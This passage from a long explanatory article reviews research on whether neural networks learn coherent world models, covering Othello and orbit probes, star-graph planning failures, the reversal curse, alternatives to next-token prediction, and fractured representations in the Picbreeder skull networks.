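They also fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. After fine-tuning on the correct force vectors for 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, it predicted the force at the other points poorly. For a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 systems with one planet each. They then ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for other systems. Five samples gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)),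 and three of the five didn't include the distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law every time.

The network predicted forces badly even when it had enough information to calculate them. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the force can't be worked out from the positions alone. The researchers therefore included the correct force at two points of every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The masses don't change along an orbit, so the network only had to apply the force's dependence on distance. It also did badly when the two bodies had similar masses.

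The experiment shows that the fine-tuned network was not applying one law to all the systems, but the five formulas don't show that it contained five definite laws. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly error, and that formula can easily vary from sample to sample.

### Positions on a line and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on networks that had learned to predict a walker's moves on a line. Every network's top prediction was always a legal move, but the probe scores, which were high when the line had two positions, fell as the researchers added more. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

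For Othello, the transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so learning to predict moves did not raise either score.

The networks were more likely to mistakenly give two different boards the same label if the same moves were legal on both. The transformer's score for distinguishing state was 0.46 on these pairs and 0.63 on other pairs. Networks fine-tuned to output the whole board often predicted a wrong board that still had the correct legal moves. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that squares that don't affect the next move are harder to read from an Othello network.

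### An Othello network as a collection of local rules

Othello networks also appear to track the board in an untidy way. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on the web forum LessWrong, describes many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One is roughly "if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and rules in later layers must then correct the mistake.

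The network finds legal moves in a similar way. If each possible line of trapped discs counts as one pattern, 1,036 patterns can make a move legal. Three of the eight layers contain single neurons that detect 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves so far, which helps because corners are rarely legal early in the game.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for neurons that follow rules. They fitted each neuron with a decision tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no questions about the board. In the layer they examined most closely, the trees predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). They then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a square legal. Away from the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to nearly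 zero in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. The neurons do what their rules describe, but the move remained more than negligibly probable in most positions, so the network must have other ways of recognising that it is legal.

None of this rules out a coherent model. Commenters on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argued that a transformer may have no neater method available. A person would update the board after each move, but eight layers are too few to do this for games of up to 60 moves. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, which would look like a mass of unrelated rules if they all happened at once.

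The tests on taxi routes and Othello openings support this reply. A network trained on random legal games passed both the compression test and the distinction test, although networks of this kind seem to work largely through local rules. A large enough collection of rules can therefore behave much like a coherent model on the task the network was trained for. It may still be a poor basis for learning something new, because it contains no single, complete representation of the board that fine-tuning could use.

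### Kepler's model and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network's failure came from avoidable design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The vectors for neighbouring bins started out unrelated, so the network had to learn from data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the released network's vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and that a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds of points. A network that represents positions this poorly can't accurately compute distances or a force that depends on their square.

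Using the coordinates as plain numbers avoids this problem, but small errors accumulate when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, and the predicted planet soon falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the input positions during training, which taught the network to tolerate errors. With the best settings for each method, plain numbers then gave better predictions than tokens at every amount of training data tested.

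But the network still didn't represent forces precisely. What changed this was the number of past positions it could see. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM·r(t)/‖r(t)‖³ · Δt²,

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, provided that the network computes the last term, which comes from the force. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and probed them for the force and for the shape of the ellipse.

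| Positions in context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With a long context, the network apparently fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it. It predicts better than the network given only two positions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The training task therefore favors Kepler's approach, and Liu and colleagues had to shorten the context to get Newton's.

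An ellipse is a valid model here because each simulated planet responds only to its sun. Its orbit is therefore an ellipse, and that ellipse, together with the planet's place and speed on it, determines all its future motion. For this data set, describing the orbits with ellipses or with forces leads to the same predictions. The predictions would differ only if something new happened, such as another star passing nearby, and the training data contain nothing of the kind. A test that checks only for forces will count a Keplerian network as a failure even though the network tracks everything its task requires.

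This reply doesn't fully answer the earlier result. Liu and colleagues' orbits all have the same central mass, whereas the sun's mass varies in Vafa and colleagues' data. Two positions wouldn't reveal that mass, because it takes at least a third to see how strongly the path bends. The evidence for both the force and the ellipse also comes only from linear probes. Liu and colleagues didn't edit the activations to check that the network uses either, or test whether a network with two positions of context learns new tasks about forces more easily.

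### Can fine-tuning miss what a network knows?

A network might also contain the right information but not use it in the way the inductive bias probe requires. Fine-tuning changes the weights in whatever way reduces the loss fastest, and with only 100 examples this may be a shortcut that bypasses that information. In the Othello probe, the right answer was an arbitrary label for each complete board, and the boards were alike because all the openings used the same ten moves in different orders. A network that stored every square perfectly might still treat similar boards similarly, and score lower for failing to distinguish them.

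Vafa and colleagues' own data give some support to this objection. They fine-tuned the Othello networks on more natural questions, such as which colour has more discs. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves answered 95.6% of them correctly, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The first transformer clearly had useful information about the board, though its probe scores were no better than the second's. The probe scores were still somewhat informative, since networks with better scores tended to do better on the new questions.

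Fine-tuning can draw on a world model if the network has one. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes models that were first explicitly trained to represent a cube puzzle and then learned to solve it. The models differed in how much initial training they received, but the later stages were the same. Accuracy after fine-tuning, and again after reinforcement learning, was higher in models where a probe could read the state of the cube more accurately. Success after fine-tuning is therefore decent evidence of a usable world model, but failure is harder to interpret.

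### Facts that follow from other facts

A coherent model should also make it possible to infer facts that were not in the training data. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested this with small artificial worlds made of states and actions. In one world with 1,024 states, the action "right" always undoes the action "left", so if going left from state 2 leads to state 1, going right from state 1 leads back to state 2. They trained their networks on 95% of the transitions between states. The other 5% could all be inferred from those transitions and the rule.

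Networks trained in the usual way, to predict each next state, learned every transition they saw but did no better than chance on the transitions they had to infer. This held for transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models (a newer kind of recurrent network), and bigger networks or longer training didn't help. In many of the errors, the network predicted that "right" led from a state to the place where "left" led, although almost every state in the training data contradicted this.

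The missing transitions never occur in training, so the loss doesn't favour learning the rule over memorising each transition separately. Hiding the intermediate states, so that the network had to predict the result of two actions in a row, raised accuracy on the unseen transitions to an average of 96% for three kinds of rule, including this one. It didn't help when the rule was that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start.

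Even then, the networks didn't follow the consequences far. Detkov and Thomson counted how many rounds of inference each unseen transition needs. In a world where the order of two actions makes no difference, a transformer trained on pairs of actions got 95% of transitions right when they followed directly from the training data, 49% when they needed a second round, 15% when they needed a third and 5% when they needed a fourth. Training on longer sequences of actions improved these figures.

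### From small networks to large ones

Most of this evidence comes from networks trained on only one kind of data, with at most a few hundred million weights (the main exception in size is the largest taxi networks, which have 1.5 billion). Large language models learn from far more varied text, including physics textbooks and descriptions of Manhattan. They don't have to infer Newton's law from a list of positions, so the orbit network's failure doesn't show that they lack it. But they may still fail to apply information that they can reproduce in text, and a few experiments have tested large language models more directly.

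In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. When the clues determined the whole arrangement, GPT-4 solved every puzzle. They also gave the models different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and checked whether the models accepted the same further clues. GPT-4 scored 0.21 on this compression test, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, scored 0.53. These models are old, and the result may not hold for their successors.

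The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues included tests of OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers couldn't fine-tune these commercial models, so they put a planet's positions at 450 times into the prompt, gave the strength of the force at ten of those times and asked the models to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. However, the test covered only five solar systems. Although the prompt said that the planet was orbiting the sun, it didn't say that the numbers were forces, so a model could have learned the law of gravity and still not applied it here.

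Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned language models with 270 million to 4 billion weights on facts from Wikidata, a public database, with the people renamed. After training on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models averaged only 1% accuracy at inferring unseen facts about grandparents or about who succeeded whom. When the sentences left out the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", accuracy rose to 73% for grandparents and 45% for successors. Neither kind of sentence taught the models to infer a person's children from facts about parents. The failure therefore also occurs in pretrained networks, though these models are small by current standards. The test also required them to recall the facts from their weights, which is harder than drawing the same conclusion from facts in a prompt.

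The small experiments probably apply most directly to models that specialise in one scientific field. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Peter Chang, who worked on the inductive bias probe, says people are training such models on data from biology, physics or robotics in the hope that they will learn things about the field that help with other tasks. Like the orbit network, these models learn mainly from records of what happened, so predicting those records accurately is weak evidence that they will be useful for a different task.

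## Does predicting one token at a time limit what is learned?

Some researchers blame next-token prediction itself for failures like these, arguing that a network trained one token at a time has no reason to look ahead. In principle the task sets no such limit. The probability of any sequence is a product of next-token probabilities,

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

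so a perfect next-token predictor could reproduce any distribution of texts, including texts whose writers planned ahead. Real predictors are imperfect, and Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that critics often confuse two different claims about them.

A model that has learned a task may still accumulate errors when it generates text. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 200 tokens has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of containing a mistake. This calculation assumes that the model predicts well whenever the text so far is correct, and a model that does so has learned the task. A program that checks the model's output and backtracks might still get a right answer from it.

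The other claim is about training, during which the network always receives the correct earlier tokens as input, a practice called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that these tokens can reveal so much of the answer that the network learns a shortcut instead of the intended computation. Checking the output wouldn't fix this, because the network never learned to predict well.

### The star-graph task

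They demonstrated the problem with a simple path-finding task. Imagine seven numbered places joined by one-way roads. From the start, 4, one arm leads to 7, then 2, then 9, and another leads to 1, then 6, then 3. The network receives the roads in random order,

2→9, 4→1, 7→2, 6→3, 4→7, 1→6,

followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 9. It must write the path 4, 7, 2, 9.

When the network learns to predict the 2, its input already contains the correct 7. Only one road leaves 7, so the network can find that road in the list and copy the other end. It can get from 2 to 9 in the same way. This shortcut fails only at the first step, because roads lead from 4 to both 7 and 1. To choose between them, the network has to work backwards from the goal: only 2 leads to 9, and only 7 leads to 2.

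A network that guesses the first step and copies the rest has a loss of about 0.69 on one token and almost none on the others. It could have learned the individual backward lookups from the later tokens, but the shortcut already predicts those tokens, so they produce almost no gradient. The first token provides little guidance because a chain with one wrong lookup ends at an unrelated place and does no better than a guess. If each of four lookups had ten candidate operations, only one of the 10,000 combinations might lower the loss. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Belief State Transformer* that once a network has perfected the shortcut, learning the right path is at least as hard as learning parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), which is notoriously difficult for gradient descent.

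Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a state-space model, on up to 200,000 graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks found the right path about as often as they would have by picking an arm at random, or 50% of the time with two arms and 20% with five. A pretrained GPT-2 did no better. When given a random first step, the networks almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

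Writing the path backwards from the goal turned every step into a single lookup, so even networks trained from scratch could learn the task. The researchers also replaced the correct answer tokens in the input with dummy tokens, so the networks had nothing to copy. Most networks then couldn't fit even the training data, but some solved the easier graphs, learning the places nearest the goal first.

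The failure depends on details of the task, which weakens it as evidence against next-token prediction. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that small transformers couldn't learn the original version even with nine places, then made it learnable with minor changes. In one version, the prompt named a random place on the correct arm instead of always naming the last one. Some examples then needed only a short chain of lookups, so the network could learn short chains before long ones. Mixing graphs of different sizes also helped. The copying shortcut was still available in both modified versions, so it can't explain the failure by itself.

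None of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the graphs grew. Hu and colleagues had also tried naming intermediate places, but it didn't work. When Frydenlund repeated the experiment with the original data settings, only 3 of 20 runs learned the task. Still, ordinary text contains easy and hard versions of many problems, so it may provide the intermediate examples that the star graph lacks. Claude 3.5 Haiku evidently learned to look ahead in at least one case, since it represented a rhyme before writing the line that led to it.

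### The reversal curse

The direction of prediction also affects which facts a model can recall. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They gave the model 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order, then asked about the fact in both directions.

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same direction | Accuracy in the reverse direction |
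|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on text that put the name before the description, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when prompted with the description. Larger models, more data and extra examples of other facts in both orders didn't help.

The loss explains why this can happen. Training on the sentence about Barrington makes the film more probable after her name. When the network predicts her name, the film hasn't appeared yet, so the network gets no practice in going from the film to the name. Bayes' rule could in principle give the reverse probability, but the loss doesn't require the network to apply it. The training data also don't contain a context that begins with the film.

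Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment, because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order GPT-4's training data stated these facts, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold personal information. The older Llama-1 models had no such training, however, and showed the same asymmetry. Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the problem lies in what they learn from training documents.

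Most remedies train the network in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained on each text forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, which greatly improved reversal. They argue that collecting more ordinary text won't remove the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%.

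But a model can answer in both directions without storing the fact in a single form that works both ways. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3 4B, a small language model from Google. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy on reversed questions stayed near 0%, although the data included many other facts in both directions. When they put a partly masked copy of each fact before the full one, accuracy rose to 45% for fictional celebrities and 17% for comparisons between nonsense words. It fell back to zero if the masks never covered the name that the reverse question asks for.

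The activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart even after this training. Given the difference between two facts' activations, a linear probe also couldn't tell whether the facts were reverses of each other or unrelated. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores each direction separately, though their tests could have missed a nonlinear link.

The curse therefore persists in at least some recent small models, including Detkov and Thomson's language models, which couldn't infer a person's children from facts about parents. These experiments don't measure how often the largest models of 2026 fail. Such models may do well on famous facts simply because their training data contain those facts in both orders.

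### What other training tasks require

Several proposed alternatives to next-token prediction require more of the vector from which the network predicts. Suppose the next two tokens are equally likely to be 00 or 11 after history P, and 01 or 10 after history Q. After either history, each token considered separately has a 50% chance of being 0. But a belief state must allow prediction of the whole future, so it has to distinguish P from Q.

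| Training task | What the final vector must provide | Must it distinguish P from Q? |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | The odds of the next token | No |
| Multi-token prediction | The odds of each of several coming tokens, separately | No |
| Belief State Transformer | The odds of a missing token, given the text on both sides of the gap | Yes |
| Next-latent prediction | The odds of the next token, and the next vector once that token is known | Yes |

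In the first two rows, the network may still predict well, because a transformer can look back at P or Q when the next token arrives.

The Belief State Transformer of Hu and colleagues has one encoder that reads the beginning of a text forwards and another that reads the end backwards. It uses both to predict the token after the beginning and the token before the end. If the second token in the example is 0, the first must be 0 after P and 1 after Q, so the forward encoder has to produce different vectors for P and Q. The researchers prove that a perfect model of this kind contains belief states. The model solved every star graph they tried, including one with two arms of 20 places, and it used no text from the end of the answer when tested. Removing either the backward encoder or the backward prediction reduced it to guessing. But training covers every pair of a beginning and an end, so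 the computation required rises steeply with the length of the text.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction takes less compute and is already in use. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, was an early example. In the simplest form, several output layers share one network, and each predicts a token a different distance ahead. When the model generates text, it can skip every output layer except the one for the next token.

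Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that predicting one extra token was enough to solve star graphs with two arms of five places. With 500,000 training examples, this method reached 100% accuracy, while next-token prediction stayed at 50%. On a logic task that required finding true-or-false values to satisfy a set of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token prediction to 87% when the network predicted seven tokens at once.

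The researchers explain the improvement with a two-layer transformer and a path of three places. The token two steps ahead is the goal, which is already in the prompt. Predicting it trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then find the place that leads there. With next-token prediction alone, both layers must learn their parts from the same error signal, and neither is useful without the other. They saw similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on larger graphs.

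Huang and colleagues also tested trees that branch at every step, where the shortcut of copying from the previous token doesn't work. Networks trained on next-token prediction learned this task as data and network size grew, but those trained on multi-token prediction usually did better. Multi-token prediction therefore helps in some way besides blocking the shortcut.

Training a model to predict further ahead can also introduce errors. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a very simple linear model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. When it had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened the connection from A to D, although the data contained no step from A to D. Both C and D lead to E, so connecting A to either one helps the model predict E.

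The same tendency appeared in transformers. On a random graph of 100 places, a transformer gave legal moves 99.5% probability with next-token prediction, but 98.5% when it predicted four tokens at once. At these rates, the chance that 20 sampled moves were all legal would fall from about 90% to 74%.

On the Manhattan taxi data, predicting eight tokens made the vectors for different routes to the same state more alike, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.69 to 0.82. But when the network treated two states differently, the difference matched the real map less often, 29% of the time instead of 36%. Zhong and colleagues reduced the illegal moves by also training each predicted vector to match the one the network later reaches, but with eight tokens this didn't restore the lost accuracy in distinguishing states.

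### Next-latent prediction

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, make the prediction of later vectors the centre of their method. They add a small network g that predicts the transformer's next final vector from the present one and the next token:

ĥ_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1})

The training loss adds two terms to the usual next-token loss. One penalizes the distance between ĥ_{t+1} and the actual h_{t+1}, and the other compares the token probabilities that the two vectors produce. Training treats h_{t+1} as a fixed target, which helps prevent the vectors from collapsing to a constant. The researchers can also apply g repeatedly to train several steps ahead. Ordinary text generation doesn't need g.

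If both predictions are perfect, h_t contains enough information to generate the entire future, because one can read off the odds of the next token, choose a token, use g to update the vector, and repeat. In the example, token 0 must lead to different vectors after P and Q, so the vectors before it must differ too. As with next-token prediction, the proof doesn't imply that the network merges histories that need the same predictions.

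The table compares the three methods. In the Countdown puzzle, the network must reach a target number by arithmetic. For example, it can make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50 by computing 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. The additional methods looked ahead up to eight steps in the taxi and Countdown tests and two in the language test.

| Measure | Next-token | Multi-token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|
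| Taxi routes to the same state given the same continuation | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Valid taxi routes with 75% of turns replaced | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Countdown problems solved | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Average accuracy on language benchmarks | 58.8% | 58.7% | 59.2% |

Next-latent prediction also solved nearly all the star graphs, including ones with seven arms, where the Belief State Transformer began to fail. On Countdown, its advantage was clearest when every method looked only one step further, with next-latent prediction solving 54.8% of problems and multi-token prediction solving 39.2%.

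The taxi result is a real but partial improvement, because the network still gave different continuations for 29% of the pairs of routes that led to the same state. For language, the evidence of a benefit is weak. In models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, next-latent prediction gave a small gain in average accuracy, which disappeared when the prediction extended only one step ahead. Next-latent prediction also made next-token predictions on held-out text slightly worse.

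Another result suggests that g can learn a reusable update rule. Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to track rearrangements of five objects in sequences of 12 steps. The transformer failed on longer sequences, as expected from its fixed depth. But g, which had learned from the transformer's vectors, stayed more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36 steps when it ran by itself after the first step.

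### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Reinforcement learning also changes the training signal. The model writes its own answer and receives a reward for the result, so it no longer has a correct answer to copy from. This alone may not be enough to solve the star graph, because a network that can already follow any arm earns its reward only if it chooses the right first step, and learning to choose that step still requires the whole chain of backward lookups.

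It is less clear whether reinforcement learning builds new representations or mainly changes how a model uses the ones it has. The cube-puzzle experiments suggest that the representations a model has before reinforcement learning matter, but they don't show how much the training changes them. Better performance after training doesn't settle the question, because a model can improve by using existing information more reliably. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same variables inside a model before and after reinforcement learning, and intervene on them to check whether their effect on the model's answers had changed.

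## Does the training task settle how a solution is represented inside?

Changing the training task can change which solution a network learns, as with the star graphs. But even two networks that solve the same task perfectly can work differently inside. For example, two networks with only two units each can compute the absolute value |x|, which is x without any minus sign, in different ways. The notation [·]₊ means the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

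Network A: y = [x]₊ + [−x]₊

Network B: y = [x + 1]₊ + 2·[−x]₊ − 1

In network A, one unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. In network B, one unit produces a straight line across the whole range from −1 to 1, and the other bends the left half of that line upwards.

| | Output at −0.5 | Output at 0.5 | Output at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Network B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
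| Network A, first unit off | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Network B, first unit off | 0 | −1 | 3 |

If all the training examples lie between −1 and 1, both networks have zero loss, so gradient descent would change neither. But their outputs differ at −2. They also respond differently to intervention. Switching off the first unit makes network A wrong only on positive inputs, but makes network B wrong in both halves of the training range. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two representations agree on all the observed data but disagree under intervention.

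The examples don't fully determine the function either. Lehman and Stanley (2026) point out in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* that a triangle wave, which rises and falls forever, also matches |x| between −1 and 1. A network that learned the wave would have found a real regularity, though not the one the experimenter intended.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

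Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two larger networks with the same output. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Users picked the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and an evolutionary algorithm made the next 15 by randomly changing the weights of the chosen networks and sometimes adding units or connections. Over many rounds, one line of pictures led to a skull.

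The researchers then trained a second network by gradient descent to match the first one's colour at every pixel. After 100,000 steps, the two skulls looked identical. Because the only inputs are pixel positions, the picture shows the network's output for every input. Researchers can also plot any hidden unit's activation at every pixel to see how the network builds up the skull.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetric patterns appear in the early layers and persist through the later ones. A single unit can create this symmetry by applying a bell-shaped function to the horizontal coordinate x, which gives the same value at x and −x. Any later unit that uses this output instead of x is symmetric too. Other units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose or the mouth. The whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the network trained by gradient descent, the hidden patterns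 are an irregular patchwork with many fine ripples. The two sides of the skull match only in the final picture, not in any of the 12 hidden layers.

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened the mouth and another made the skull wink, while the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem without affecting the fruit, while weights in the trained version that changed the size of the apple also changed its stem.

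They call the trained network's representation *fractured* and *entangled*:

- It is fractured if the network handles one regularity in several disconnected places, for example by computing the left and right halves of the skull separately. The opposite is *unified*.
- It is entangled if things that should vary independently affect each other, such as the size of the apple and its stem. The opposite is *factored*.

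Fracture is like copied and pasted code, where correcting one copy doesn't correct the others. According to the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, ordinary training towards a fixed target tends to produce such representations, including in large models.

The comparison has some good controls. The Picbreeder networks had evolved irregular wiring, so Kumar and colleagues rewrote each as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. The network they trained by gradient descent had the same layout and mixture of activation functions, so some setting of its weights would have produced the orderly arrangement. Standard networks, whose units only replace negative numbers with zero, learned similarly disorderly patterns.

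They also checked whether the trained network might be orderly along directions that don't line up with single units. Redrawing its activations along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, showed only slightly more order. Changing weights along random directions, rather than one at a time, still produced meaningful variations in the evolved network and distortions in the trained one. These results make it unlikely that rotating the activations would reveal a hidden order, but they don't rule out a more complicated recoding.

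### How much does the skull show?

In this experiment, the training task didn't settle how the solution was represented, because the same layout and target allowed two very different internal arrangements. The implications for networks trained on large bodies of text are much less clear.

A network that learns one picture from all of its pixels has nothing to generalise to. It is also trained on only one skull, so using a shared mechanism for the skull's two sides brings no benefit on other examples. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two, four, eight or trillions of skulls to find out whether its representation eventually becomes unified, but they did not run this experiment.

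Transformers also have a kind of reuse that the skull network lacks. They apply the same weights at every position, so whatever they learn to do in one part of a text is available in every other part. The skull network receives the position as a number, and nothing in its layout makes the two sides share weights. (Different layers of a transformer have separate weights, so it could still learn the same thing more than once.)

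The evolved networks are also an unusual standard of comparison. People tend to like symmetry, and they chose these pictures from among a vast number of uninteresting ones. Picbreeder also changed weights at random, so a network had more descendants if changes to its weights often produced attractive pictures. Varying a weight by hand therefore tests for a property that this selection favoured and that gradient descent on one target does not reward.

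The evolutionary algorithm alone doesn't seem to be enough. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used the same algorithm to try to reproduce given Picbreeder images, without people making the selections. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. The skull's history may be part of the explanation, since its ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like a face, and later features built on that symmetry. Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models lack this kind of ordering because they are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and so learn separate bits of arithmetic for each use. That is speculation, but researchers could test it by changing the order of the training data.

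For large models, the evidence in the original paper comes mostly from inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 could add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave a wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three trials. GPT-4 got such sums right. In 2025, the image generator in GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Kumar and colleagues take such cases as signs of separate mechanisms for the same operation. But a single mechanism could also give different results if some inputs reach it in a less usable form. Telling these explanations apart requires looking inside the model.

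Results from language models are mixed. Kisako's group found that five small models used much the same connections whether a sum was written in digits or in words, which suggests one shared mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two pathways, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that finds its last digit. Kumar and colleagues cite this as a sign of fracture, but the pathways compute different things, so one could equally call it factored. The many local rules in the Othello networks are a better example of fracture.

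### Tests of the hypothesis since 2025

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, gave its connections new random weights and trained it by gradient descent. With suitable settings, many of the hidden patterns became left-right symmetric, though the network never became as orderly as the original. The researchers also trained a densely connected network, then repeatedly removed units whose patterns nearly duplicated another unit's and retrained the rest. This reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its patterns clearer and more symmetric. Other pruning methods that left the same number of weights didn't have this effect.

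The result also depended on the number of layers. Each picture had its own best depth, and the score fell sharply for networks slightly shallower or deeper. The score is the share of weights that can change a little while a vision-language model still recognises the object. Its weakness is that it counts a weight with almost no effect the same as one that neatly opens the mouth when changed.

*Are UFOs Real?*, by Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), whose authors include two from the original skull study, changes the loss. They train a small second network alongside the main one. It receives a hidden unit's pattern over the whole picture, compresses it to two numbers and tries to restore it. The main network then minimises

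L = L_task + λ · L_restore,

where L_restore is the error of the restored patterns and λ sets how much it counts. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the main network lowers its loss by making its hidden units more regular. (The researchers rescale every pattern, so shrinking the activations doesn't help.)

With this extra term, gradient descent produced a butterfly network with many more symmetric hidden patterns. The method failed from some random starting points, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Still, these two studies suggest that gradient descent itself doesn't cause the irregularity. The ordinary loss doesn't favour regular arrangements, but gradient descent can reach more regular ones when the wiring or a modified loss does.

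Lehman and Stanley tested whether the difference matters for later learning. Training a network on new data often destroys what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They retrained the skull networks on only one region of the picture, first to produce a skull with an open mouth and then to restore the original, and repeated this cycle 30 times. They measured the damage to the rest of the picture, which was left out of the retraining. The evolved skull stayed largely intact, while the conventionally trained one gradually degraded. They got the same result for two changes to the butterfly and one to the apple.

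This test would be biased on its own, because the new target pictures came from changing single weights in the evolved networks. The researchers therefore used an image-editing program to make new versions of the skull, with an open mouth or a smaller nose. By a pixel-by-pixel measure, the evolved network changed more than the conventionally trained one at first, but the conventionally trained one did worse after 26 to 67 rounds. When the researchers used the same program to paint an X on one side of the skull, which fits no regularity in the evolved network, all the networks forgot badly.

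The better evidence comes from networks that all learned by gradient descent. Lehman and Stanley trained some butterfly networks with an extra loss that penalized hidden units for responding differently to mirrored pixels. They used that loss only in the initial training, but it reduced later forgetting by 47%. Training in the wrong symmetry, top to bottom, increased forgetting. So a network's internal arrangement can affect what happens to it later even when it doesn't affect current performance. These results come from small networks and pictures with an obvious symmetry, and nobody has shown the same for a language model.

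### Two algorithms for adding on a clock

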